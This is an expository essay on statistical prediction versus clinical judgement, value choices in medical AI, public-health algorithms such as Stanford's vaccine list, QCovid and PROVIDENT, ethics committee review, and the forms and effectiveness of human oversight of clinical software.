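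The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even a simple formula with equal weights, like Burgess's tally, often predicts better than an expert, provided that somebody has picked sensible factors. Part of the advantage is consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a tired expert may not, and two rested experts may disagree. Experts still have the important job of deciding which factors the formula should count.

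Recht gives a more general explanation. Take all the patients whose records look the same to the formula, and let $q$ be the share who go on to have the event. The forecaster gives them all the same probability, $p$. A common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The average score for this group is

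$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. In other words, the best possible prediction is the group's own rate.

Once a formula has the group rates right, a doctor's judgement can improve on it only by adding new information. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them will bleed. A formula that gives everyone a 20% risk has a Brier score of 0.16. A doctor who studies the same records is more worried about half the patients, so she gives that half 30% and the rest 10%. If her worry has no basis, the score worsens to 0.17. If the two halves really do have risks of 30% and 10%, the score improves to 0.15, but she must then have noticed something that the formula did not have.

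Recht describes the contest between clinical judgement and statistical formulas as rigged, because its rules require machine-readable data and a short list of outcomes, and judge everyone on averages. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what might be wrong with a patient. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that the person affected cares more about their own outcome than about the average.

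A patient who wants the best outcome has reason to choose the method that is right more often, unless someone knows something further about their case. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals in this way. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered the medical version of this argument ten years later. He wrote that if each patient were so unique that statistics could not apply, the doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

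### Broken legs

Meehl gave an example of relevant knowledge that a formula lacks. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

The supermarket ibuprofen is a weaker example of a broken leg, because it changes the risk without settling the outcome. Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such things, but he held that "always the actuary will have the final word". He insisted that someone should count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted one, and should ignore them if they still do worse than the formula.

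People see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding a formula. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make more wrong changes than right ones. Hypothetical figures show how this can happen even when some of the exceptions are real. Suppose a formula predicts whether patients will need a lower dose within a month, and is right for 800 out of 1,000. A doctor overrides it for 100 patients. Twenty are true exceptions, and the doctor corrects all 20. The other 80 only look unusual, and the formula is right for 64 of them, its usual 80%. By reversing all 80, the doctor corrects 16 more errors but creates 64 new ones. Correct predictions fall from 800 to 772, whereas overriding only the 20 true exceptions would have raised them to 820. The doctor would do better than the formula only if at least 38 of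 the 100 overrides were true exceptions.

This mistake is easy to make because every patient is unusual in some way. One has a rare job and another had a strange reaction to a drug in childhood, but most such details don't change the outcome much. Doctors also get poor feedback on these decisions. A doctor who withholds a blood thinner because a patient "seems frail" will usually see no bleed and feel vindicated, but most frail patients would not have bled on the drug either.

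An override can be sensible even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Stopping a drug because of a 20% chance of a severe allergy may be good medicine if a substitute is available. The doctor accepts the prediction but applies a different threshold for action, so counting correct predictions would unfairly record the override as a failure.

### What doctors know that the record lacks

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout argue for formulas as a rule about "social prediction" when the person and the formula have the same evidence. Doctors who examine patients often have more evidence than the formula, and their record is better.

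Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that tested doctors and statistical rules on the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and appendicitis, and made 46 comparisons. In 36 of these, doctors and rules missed a similar proportion of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases than the doctors in eight comparisons. In the other two it missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms, so no rule did better than the doctors on both measures.

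In one study of 8,138 emergency patients, doctors judged that 67% had less than a 15% chance of a clot in the lung, and 3.0% of those patients turned out to have one. A checklist called the PERC rule cleared only 24% of patients, of whom 1.3% had a clot. Much of the difference between the doctors and the checklist came from their thresholds. The checklist is safer for the patients it clears, but it leaves many more facing further tests. The better choice depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

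This review is a reason not to apply Meehl's conclusion to all of medicine, but it doesn't vindicate doctors' judgement in general. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, though they thought the most common problem would make the rules look better than they were. In many of the studies, doctors filled in the items the rule uses before giving their opinion, which may have made that opinion more accurate. The rules came from research published by early 2013, so most were simple regressions rather than models trained on whole hospital records.

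A Danish study, Ribers and Ullrich's *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), distinguishes between what doctors learn from patient records and what they learn in the consulting room. It looked at patients with suspected urinary infections whose family doctors had sent a sample to a laboratory. Results take several days, so the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before they arrive. Because all these patients were tested, the researchers knew who had a bacterial infection whether or not the doctor had treated it. This avoids the distortion behind the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

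The doctors and the model each had something to add because they relied on different information. The model was trained on the patients' age, income, past prescriptions, earlier test results and much else, including data on other household members. The doctors could also hear the patient describe the symptoms, test the urine with a dipstick and, in some clinics, look at it under a microscope. On average, they relied more on these observations than on the patient's background, and over a third did not use the background information at all.

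Ribers and Ullrich then simulated three policies:

| Simulated policy | All antibiotic prescriptions | Prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection | Bacterial infections treated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give doctors the model's prediction | −25.4% | −44.4% | −13.2% |
| Make doctors care more about resistance | −25.4% | −33.4% | −20.0% |
| Move prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients using the model alone | −10.0% | −25.2% | no change |

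Doctors with the prediction cut unnecessary prescriptions the most, but they left more infected patients untreated while they waited for the laboratory. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to resistance. Letting doctors decide gave the largest gain when resistance was weighted as the average doctor weights it, but someone who cared much less about resistance might prefer the third policy. These results come from simulations, which assume that doctors combine the prediction with their own findings in the way the researchers modelled. Trials are needed to test whether real doctors do this.

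The doctors also disagreed about values. The average doctor counted the social cost of one more antibiotic prescription as 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The average doctor should therefore prescribe when the chance of a bacterial infection exceeds 56%. A doctor one standard deviation below the average would prescribe at 43%, and one above would wait until 69%. A patient with a 50% chance would get an antibiotic only from the doctor with the 43% threshold, even if all three agreed about the risk. In a revised version of the paper, Ribers and Ullrich (2023) again found variation in both diagnostic skill and this trade-off.

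### Whose values the software follows

Software with a single standard might treat patients more evenly than doctors whose values vary this much, but McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best*, warns that it might also impose the wrong values on all of them. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival. The ranking suited patients who wanted to live as long as possible, but a patient who preferred fewer months with less sickness would see the treatment they wanted lower down, with no sign that the order reflected a choice of values.

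McDougall fears a return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She calls for *value-flexible* AI, in which each patient's own goals drive the ranking from the start. But this is an argument for better software at least as much as for human judgement. She also acknowledges research showing that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients, and that even fewer adjust treatment to patients' preferences.

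One reply to McDougall is that Watson only gave advice, so the doctor and patient could still choose an amber treatment from the list. She answers that a patient's values should shape the ranking, not come in afterwards as a reaction to it. Her worry is plausible, since people tend to favour whatever comes first, but how much it matters in practice is an empirical question. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring it with a method from research on leaflets and other patient decision aids. Researchers can check *value-congruence*, meaning whether patients end up with the treatment that fits their values. If patients who use a ranked list end up with that treatment less often than patients who don't, McDougall is right about that list.

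A more radical reply is that patients could state their values once and software could apply them from then on. This looks feasible for a choice such as whether to continue rivaroxaban, and a questionnaire may even capture the patient's view better than a hurried doctor's guess. This approach works less well when patients have never experienced the options they are comparing. Someone may say they could not bear a feeding tube and later find it tolerable, or form a view about chemotherapy only while talking it through. Priorities also change as an illness advances, so patients would have to keep updating their answers.

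Hindocha and Badea (2021), in *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine*, look to clinicians for help in building ethics into healthcare AI. Clinicians know which dilemmas come up in practice, but the Danish doctors show why it is hard to model a system on them. A system that copied one doctor's conduct would also copy that doctor's view of resistance, while averaging many doctors would produce a compromise that no patient had agreed to.

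### Inductive risk

Philosophers have a separate argument, called the argument from inductive risk, that values enter earlier, when someone decides that the evidence is good enough. In the standard version, Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we should demand far stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

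The developers of a risk model make judgements even when the model only gives the doctor a probability, such as 12%, and leaves the threshold open. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this objection. Anyone who reports 12% has already accepted that the figure is accurate enough to report. The developers have also decided how to label doubtful cases, what to do about missing blood tests and when to stop testing. If they expect doctors to withhold treatment from low-scoring patients, they should check the low scores with particular care.

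Van Bouwel's *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality* describes a broad consensus among philosophers of science that value-free science is not achievable, though some still defend it as an ideal. For medical AI, the argument shows that people must make value judgements while they build and approve a model. It gives much less support to having a doctor review every output, except where an error would be more serious for some patients than for others, as with the lithium tremor.

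### Dignity, trust and the clinical relationship

Some people hold that a patient is owed a human decision-maker even if software would decide just as well. On this view, a person who may lose a drug they depend on, such as an opioid for chronic pain, deserves a hearing from someone who can understand what the loss would mean, and treating them only as a score fails to respect them. But a human decision can be just as disrespectful. A doctor who refuses the opioid in thirty seconds because of a red flag on the screen has not heard the patient, and a patient who suffers an avoidable overdose gains little from a person having made the mistake. The argument therefore supports a right to a hearing, especially before someone refuses or withdraws a treatment, but doesn't show that a person must check every routine prescription.

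The argument from trust is that patients rely on a doctor's loyalty as well as the doctor's accuracy. They may tell a familiar doctor that they have stopped taking their tablets or that they drink more than they had admitted. Human judgement is useful when the doctor learns facts like these that the prediction lacks. But a patient who trusts a kind doctor over a more accurate tool may come to harm, and some patients may find it easier to admit to drinking on a form than in person.

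Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, ask what care looks like "when one is dealing with data as much as people". If software took over the paperwork and arithmetic, doctors could spend longer with patients, but a hospital could also use the saved time to book more appointments. The value of the relationship between doctor and patient is a good reason to protect their conversations, but a poor reason to have the doctor repeat the software's calculations.

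### Which judgements need a person in each case

As long as records are incomplete, a person has to look for missing facts in each case, but that person need not also combine the facts. If many patients buy ibuprofen, a hospital can add a question about it to its form and let a formula weigh the answer. People can also notice exceptions that no form anticipates. Because they see more exceptions than there are, a hospital could ask anyone who overrides a prediction to name the fact behind the override, and later count how often such overrides were right. "Not relevant", one of the reasons staff can choose in the Florida overdose alert, would not be specific enough. Staff also need practice at noticing exceptions, and Recht warns that people who spend too long deferring to software lose their expertise.

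People mostly need to interpret causes when they design or revise a system. Experts can correct the asthma pattern once for every later patient, and programmers can write a rule that links ramipril to a cough. A doctor who has to remember these things at each consultation will sometimes forget. Harms nobody has described before are an exception, because someone has to suspect the drug before anyone can write the rule.

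Someone should be answerable for every case, but that person need not review every case in advance. A chief pharmacist could answer for thousands of automated dose checks, much as an airline's head of maintenance answers for inspections that other people carry out. This arrangement is useful only if the pharmacist can see the errors and has the power to change the system or switch it off, rather than just taking the blame when it fails.

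Whether a person needs to weigh values in every case is still contested. A committee can set defaults, and a questionnaire may be enough when a patient understands two outcomes and has a settled view of them. The case for a conversation is stronger when the outcomes are unfamiliar or the patient's priorities are changing. Measuring value-congruence, or how often patients get the treatment that fits what they care about, is one way to compare questionnaires with conversations. Without that comparison, hospitals that replace the conversation with a questionnaire are guessing, as are those that assume their doctors are having the conversation.

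## Strategic decisions and ethical review in public health

A strategic decision, made before software ranks anyone, sets what the ranking is for, whom it covers, where the cut-off falls and how much staff time or medicine to commit. It therefore governs many individual decisions. Ethical review is scrutiny of a planned use by people who are independent of it. A doctor checking a single output wants to know whether the software is right about one patient, while the people who make or review a strategic decision have to work out what will happen to everyone if the software does exactly what its designers intended.

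The difference is clearest in public health, where one strategic decision can affect thousands or millions of people before anyone looks at an individual case.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used an algorithm to choose which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The list included only seven residents and fellows, who are doctors in training. Stanford had over 1,300 of them, many working on the front lines, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 91*. In a letter reported by Michigan Public (2020), their chief residents complained that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March and saw no patients in person.

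The algorithm seems to have been a points score written by people, not a machine-learned model. According to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), staff earned points for their age and their "location", such as a nursing unit. Residents received no points for location because they had no assigned one, and fewer points for age because they were young. The location score therefore did not distinguish doctors without a fixed unit from people who worked away from patients.

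Checking individual outputs would probably not have exposed this problem, because recalculating one resident's score would have given the same low number. The problem was obvious only in the whole list, where anyone could have found it without technical skill by counting the 5,000 names by job.

People with the power to change the list may have known about the problem in time to fix it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the residents alleged that Stanford found the error on a Tuesday and chose not to change the plan before releasing it that Thursday. A Stanford manager reportedly told protesters that ethicists had worked on the algorithm for weeks. If so, their work was not ethical review in the sense used here, because people who design a score are not independent of it.

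More than 200 residents and fellows protested on 18 December. Stanford apologised, and by 24 December it had a new method that put more weight on exposure to Covid in clinical work (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, The Stanford Daily, 2020).

Even with the missing locations filled in, the hospital would still have had to choose between aims. The California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID 19 Vaccine Phase 1A* (2020) gave two initial goals, which were to keep essential health services running and to prevent severe illness in those at highest risk. Points for exposure serve the first goal, because a hospital can't run a Covid ward if its doctors are off sick, while points for age serve the second, because older people are more likely to become severely ill. A 29-year-old intensive care doctor and a 64-year-old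 administrator have strong claims under different goals, so somebody has to decide how many points each claim deserves.

### QCovid and the shielding list

Early in the pandemic, England's National Health Service (NHS) drew up a list of "clinically extremely vulnerable" people and advised them to shield by staying at home and avoiding contact with others. The list had 1.3 million people by 12 April 2020, according to *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown*, a report by the UK's National Audit Office (2021). Between 18 April and 7 May, general practitioners and other clinicians reviewed patients and added another 900,000.

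In February 2021 the NHS extended the list using QCovid, a risk model that University of Oxford researchers developed for England's chief medical officer. It estimated a person's risk of catching the virus and becoming seriously unwell. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives its inputs as age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, and certain conditions and treatments. The earlier list depended mainly on single diagnoses, so it could miss someone whose moderate risks added up to a high one. NHS England approved the tool on 15 February, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. The next day Harries, Benger and Powis, three senior doctors in government and the NHS, wrote to colleagues explaining how it would work.

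This time, doctors reviewed the decision after it was made. A letter to GPs, available from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), explained that NHS Digital would add patients directly to the list "to act as quickly as possible and reduce GP workload". GPs could then add or remove anyone based on their clinical judgement or at the patient's request. At five minutes per patient, reviewing 1.5 million people in advance would have taken GPs 125,000 hours during a vaccination campaign.

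QCovid added about 1.5 million people to the list, bringing the total to 3.7 million, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Pulse's *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid* reported that 275,000 of those added were under 40 and 683,000 were over 70. The over-70s already qualified for a vaccine by age. About 820,000 others, whom the NHS had not yet invited, were given higher priority.

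People on the list were offered an earlier vaccine and advised to shield, and the threshold formula justifies a different cut-off for each. An earlier vaccine does little harm to someone whose true risk is low, apart from delaying another person's dose, so a fairly low threshold makes sense. Shielding can mean weeks without seeing family or going to work, so its threshold should be higher. The single list used one cut-off for both. The damage was limited because shielding was only advice, and the advice ended on 1 April, about six weeks after the letters went out. In a longer programme, separate thresholds would have been much better.

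Having GPs review the list afterwards was sensible because they could correct facts about particular patients, such as a wrong diagnosis in the record. But a GP with a dozen flagged patients could not tell whether the national cut-off was too low or whether the model overestimated risk in one ethnic group. Only someone with national figures could check either. The counts of people added to the list also do not measure how many of them avoided serious illness as a result.

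A correct flag is also useless if nobody acts on it. In 2020 the NHS could not reach 375,000 people on the original list because their records had missing or wrong telephone numbers, a problem that a better risk model would not have fixed.

### Forecasting overdoses by neighbourhood

PROVIDENT, a research project in the US state of Rhode Island, predicted overdose deaths by neighbourhood rather than by patient. Its model used past deaths, ambulance calls, prescriptions and census data to select the 20% of the state's 809 neighbourhoods at highest risk over the next six months. Organisations that help people who use drugs could then decide where to send, for example, a van with naloxone and clean syringes.

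Rhode Island's health department made the main strategic choices with the researchers before the trial. It limited the selection to 20% of neighbourhoods because the organisations could not realistically prioritise more. It also required that the selected neighbourhoods contain at least 40% of overdose deaths, and in validation they contained 44%. More than half of the deaths happened in neighbourhoods that the model did not select, although selected neighbourhoods had, on average, about three times as many deaths as unselected ones. The model also had to select at least one neighbourhood in every municipality so that each could take part in the trial. This spreads help across the state, but a town with low overdose risk may get a place that would otherwise have gone to a higher-risk neighbourhood in Providence.

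The researchers randomised the state's 39 cities and towns. The model made predictions for all of them, but the organisations could see the selected neighbourhoods on an online map in only about half. Both groups kept their usual overdose reports and resources. A copy of the trial's registration on the clinical trials site Syfrah lists the main outcome as the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents over 2.75 years.

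The comparison group is essential because overdose deaths across Rhode Island have fallen by 50% since 2022, according to Providence Business News' *Overdose deaths in R.I. fall for third year in a row*. Without a comparison group, the model could easily have been credited with a decline that was happening anyway.

The trial ended in August 2024. The team posted results to the trial registry on 9 April 2026 and discussed its findings two weeks later in an NDARC webinar, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). The team does not appear to have published a journal article yet on whether overdoses fell, but it has published a study of whether anyone used the predictions, which had to happen before they could prevent an overdose.

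Skinner, Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, tracked 36 staff at three organisations. They counted how many high-risk neighbourhoods the staff clicked on at least once, comparing those the map marked as priorities with those in towns where it hid the predictions. The last column adjusts for factors such as poverty and recent ambulance calls. A ratio of 1 means that showing the prediction made no difference.

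| Period | Clicked, prediction shown | Clicked, prediction hidden | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 – Jun 2022 | 92% | 52% | 1.67 |
| Jun – Nov 2022 | 29% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Nov 2022 – Jul 2023 | 61% | 43% | 1.29 |
| Jul – Dec 2023 | 54% | 23% | 2.41 |
| Dec 2023 – Jul 2024 | 32% | 33% | 0.97 |

Staff paid attention to the predictions at first, but the effect had disappeared by the last period. The ratios are imprecise, and the one for the third period is compatible with no effect. Clicks are also weak evidence of where the vans went. Staff clicked on 630 neighbourhoods but completed planning or assessment surveys for only 84.

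Skinner and colleagues suggest that training at the launch may have boosted early use, and that some staff later kept returning to neighbourhoods the model had selected in the past. Those neighbourhoods may no longer be at high risk. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* (Skinner, Goedel and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.9% of neighbourhoods were in the high-risk group in all six rounds of predictions, while another 18.7% were in it several times. Staff who rely on old predictions would miss many of the changes the model is meant to detect.

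Even if staff follow the predictions, overdoses may not fall. Better predictions can only improve where help goes, so their value depends on how well the help works. A separate and larger American trial helped communities expand naloxone distribution, addiction treatment and safer prescribing. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* reports 47.2 opioid deaths per 100,000 people in those communities and 51.7 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

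### What an ethics committee asks

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in 2021. Twenty experts in fields such as medicine, law and human rights contributed to it, according to ICTworks. The guidance has six principles: protect human autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency; foster accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), endorses these principles.

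A committee can't decide whether to approve a project from principles this broad alone. Suppose a company wants to test a new blood thinner and have software set each participant's dose from their age, weight, kidney function and blood tests. The committee would need to turn the principles into questions about this trial.

Before they consent, trial participants should know that software sets the dose, whether a doctor can change it, and whether the company will keep their data to train other products. They can leave the trial at any time, but it is hard to remove the influence of their data from a model already trained on it. Public-health programmes often can't ask for individual consent. PROVIDENT, for example, could not have asked every resident of Rhode Island before mapping overdose risk. A committee can instead require public notice and limits on what users see. PROVIDENT's map was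 password-protected and showed areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, not individuals. *Ethical challenges and opportunities for integrating predictive analytics in community-based overdose prevention* (Allen, Urmanche and colleagues, 2026) reports that local services have begun to adopt such tools, so these questions now arise outside trials too.

To assess whether the software is fair, the committee should ask for its error rates in each group of patients and ask who is missing from its data. If few people with kidney disease were in the training data, the software could recommend dangerous doses for them even if its overall error rate is low. WHO similarly warns that a system built on data from rich countries may perform badly in poorer ones.

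Accurate outputs can cause foreseeable harm, as can obvious dangers such as a wrong dose. If police used a correct overdose map to decide where to make arrests, people who use drugs might avoid vans that supply naloxone. The committee should therefore ask who else could obtain the output and what they might do with it.

The investigators should state in advance what would make them pause the trial. Suppose 2% of patients on a standard blood thinner have a major bleed, so that 4 bleeds in the first 200 patients would be normal. If the rule is to pause at nine bleeds, the trial will pause by mistake only about once in 50 times when the software is as safe as standard care. But if the software raises the true rate to 5%, the rule will detect this by the 200th patient only two times in three. Pausing at seven bleeds would detect it nearly nine times in ten, but would cause a false alarm about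 one time in nine. The committee has to decide which mistake is worse, and this is a value judgement, much like setting a decision threshold. It should also ask whether the company may update the software during the trial, because bleeds under the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

If a company recruits participants in Tanzania but plans to sell its dosing software only in Europe, people in Tanzania take on risk for other people's benefit. Digital Watch's *WHO issues first global report on AI in health* also reports WHO's warning against overestimating what AI can do at the expense of the core investments needed for universal health coverage. For example, a clinic with no reliable supply of blood thinners has little use for software that fine-tunes the dose.

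WHO added guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024. These models take in text, images and other data and can generate text on almost any subject, which makes them harder to review in advance. Investigators can test a dosing formula across the full range of ages and weights, but they can't list everything a chatbot might tell a participant who reports black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. An ethics committee can require tests on such dangerous cases and a quick route to a human doctor. For models in large-scale use, WHO also recommends independent audits after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age and race.

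### Is ethical review up to the job?

Critics object that ethical review is slow, that committees lack technical expertise, and that their work ends when they approve a project. There is some evidence for all three objections.

Delay can cost lives in a pandemic. If a committee had held up QCovid for two months, the model would have arrived after the shielding advice ended. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), an interview study of research ethics committees in Tanzania, reports that committees without their own specialists have to wait for outside experts. The interviews don't show how long these delays last, and not every project needs a long review. The check that Stanford's list needed would have taken an afternoon at most. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) rated 62 of 114 AI-related trials as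 low-risk, 49 as medium-risk and only three as high-risk. Committees could clear many low-risk trials quickly and save their time for the others.

The objection about expertise is partly right. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025) cites a 2017 review of 106 ethics courses, none of which offered targeted training on AI in healthcare, though courses may well have improved since. A more serious problem is that European guidance, according to the paper, lists concerns for applicants to address without explaining how a committee should judge their answers. A committee of doctors, lawyers and lay members can ask whether software that predicts cost will find the sickest patients. It probably can't tell whether a neural network has learned something like the asthma pattern, and a confident applicant could easily reassure the committee. For questions like that, it needs a statistician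 with no stake in the project, even if this causes some delay.

The third objection is the most serious. The head of one Tanzanian committee's secretariat called monitoring after approval "nearly impossible given staff and financial limitations". Yet a committee approves a tool based on a forecast of how people will use it, and that use can change quickly. In PROVIDENT, staff examined 92% of the neighbourhoods marked as priorities in the first period, but 32% two years later. A committee that looked only at the first period would have missed the fall.

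Approvals could expire after a year unless the team reports the tool's errors, its use and any harm. This costs a committee less than doing the monitoring itself, but it relies on reports from people who usually want the project to continue. An outside auditor would be more independent, but a committee that can't afford to follow up its own approvals probably can't pay for one.

Ethics committees mostly review research, so some public health decisions never reach them. As a research project, PROVIDENT needed approval from a university board before it could show outreach workers a map. Stanford could release its vaccine list without such approval because a hospital allocating doses among its own staff is not doing research. Health systems that want independent review of such decisions have to set it up themselves before the doses arrive.

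## Forms of human oversight and what the law requires

An ethics committee that reviews dosing software before launch and a pharmacist who checks a single dose both provide human oversight, and laws and professional policies often use that term for both. Unlike the committee, the pharmacist can usually stop only a bad dose, not the software itself.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, popularised three terms for forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while people monitor it and can intervene. With a human in command, people decide whether, where and how to use the system.

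A clinic for people who take warfarin could use all three. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose differs between patients and changes over time, so patients have regular blood tests. The result, called the INR, shows how slowly the blood clots, and most patients aim for a value between 2 and 3. Clots are more likely below that range, and bleeding is more likely above it. Suppose the clinic buys software that calculates each patient's next dose from past doses and results.

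At first a pharmacist is in the loop, meaning that she sees every proposed dose and can change it before it reaches the patient. A year later, the clinic lets the software text new doses straight to patients while she watches the day's changes on a screen, which puts her on the loop. She can phone a patient to correct a dose or stop the software, but the patient may already have taken the wrong dose. The clinic's directors are in command throughout. They might limit the software to adults with stable results, forbid it to change a dose by more than 10%, and switch it off if serious bleeds increase.

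The clinic needs someone in command whether the pharmacist is in the loop or on the loop, because a person who sees one dose at a time cannot easily notice that the software gives every patient slightly too much. The expert group also acknowledged that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

Even "in the loop" oversight covers different ways of working. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output, from a concurrent one, in which the clinician sees the output from the start. A pharmacist who has already settled on 4 mg will notice if the software proposes 6 mg. If she sees the 6 mg first, she may look for reasons to accept it. But the sequential workflow takes longer because she has to work out every dose herself.

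### From advice to action

Software that suggests a dose needs different controls from software that sends the dose to the patient. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale, which the warfarin software can illustrate.

| Level | Name | What the warfarin software might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Plot the patient's past doses and results |
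| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggest 4 mg a day, leaving the pharmacist to write the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Draft the prescription and send it once the pharmacist approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Change a stable patient's dose by up to 10% without asking |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the treatment for months, changing doses, test dates and the plan itself |

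Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action within a workflow, so one product can be at several levels. The warfarin software could be at A3 for a small dose change and at A1 for stopping the drug before surgery. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it each time. The system is further described by its influence on the decision, how far ahead it acts and whether its scope can change.

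Software moves from A1 to A2 when it starts to prepare an action that a computer can carry out. At A1 the pharmacist has to enter the drug, dose and timing herself, and she may notice something odd as she does. At A2 the prescription is complete and she can approve it with one click, so a mistake in a detail she didn't look at will reach the patient. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the system releases anything.

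At A3, unlike A2, the software acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. If the pharmacist is at lunch, an A3 dose goes out instead of waiting for her, as an A2 prescription would. By the time she reviews it, she may only be able to limit any harm. The clinic therefore has to rely on evidence, gathered in advance, that the software is safe for this kind of patient and action. Utah is already piloting something similar for repeat prescriptions.

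Liu and Liu suggest two documents for this purpose. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital's rules set out which drugs a nurse may prescribe. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the particular workplace and to the remaining risks. If the conditions are no longer met, for example because the laboratory changes its INR test, the clinic should withhold the action, move the software down a level or suspend it. Liu and Liu accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and do not treat a higher level as progress.

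The scheme still needs testing, including, as Liu and Liu acknowledge, on whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. The Florida overdose alert, for example, is hard to classify. It preselects an order for naloxone, which the doctor confirms while trying to prescribe something else. The alert appears to fit A2, but if the doctor clicks without reading, the authorisation isn't informed. The alert then works much as it would at A3, except that the order is in the doctor's name.

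### Thirty seconds and a sign-off button

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge whether such a sign-off is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The person must have *causal power*, which is enough ability to change what the system does or causes, and *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the system, its current state, the ways they could intervene and the likely effects. They also need the *self-control* to act on their own decisions and stay attentive, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to do what the role requires.

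Suppose the warfarin pharmacist has to sign off 120 doses in an hour, which gives her thirty seconds for each. One patient has an INR of 2.4, and the software proposes no change. But yesterday a doctor elsewhere prescribed the patient clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise the INR, and the software has no record of the prescription.

The pharmacist has the power to refuse the dose. But if she has to open another screen, calculate a dose by hand and type a reason, refusing may take five minutes, the time she has for ten patients. She can therefore refuse any particular dose, but only a few in total. She has even less power if the software sends every unanswered dose at five o'clock.

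Her access to information is worse. In thirty seconds she can see that 2.4 is within the range, but she won't find out about the antibiotic unless the screen lists prescriptions from other clinics. Extra time would help only if she could open the other doctor's records or phone the patient.

She may also start out alert but be exhausted by the time she reaches the ninetieth patient, which is a failure of self-control in this sense even though it isn't her fault. Her intentions are probably good, but if the clinic ranks staff by the number of doses they approve, she has a reason to clear the queue.

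By this definition, she isn't overseeing the clarithromycin patient's dose effectively, however conscientious she is. Her employer controls most of the remedies, because it decides how many patients she gets, what her screen displays and how hard it is to refuse a dose. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers can't stop an ill-intentioned overseer but can encourage good intentions by making the work more satisfying. For example, the clinic might later tell the pharmacist which of her corrections prevented a problem.

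Sterz and colleagues accept the objection that "sufficient" power and "fitting" intentions are vague, and note that the same exercise of oversight can be effective in one context and ineffective in another. For example, thirty seconds may well be enough to decide whether to offer naloxone. A clinic can use the definition to decide what to examine, but it could only find out how long a warfarin check needs by running a test with known errors.

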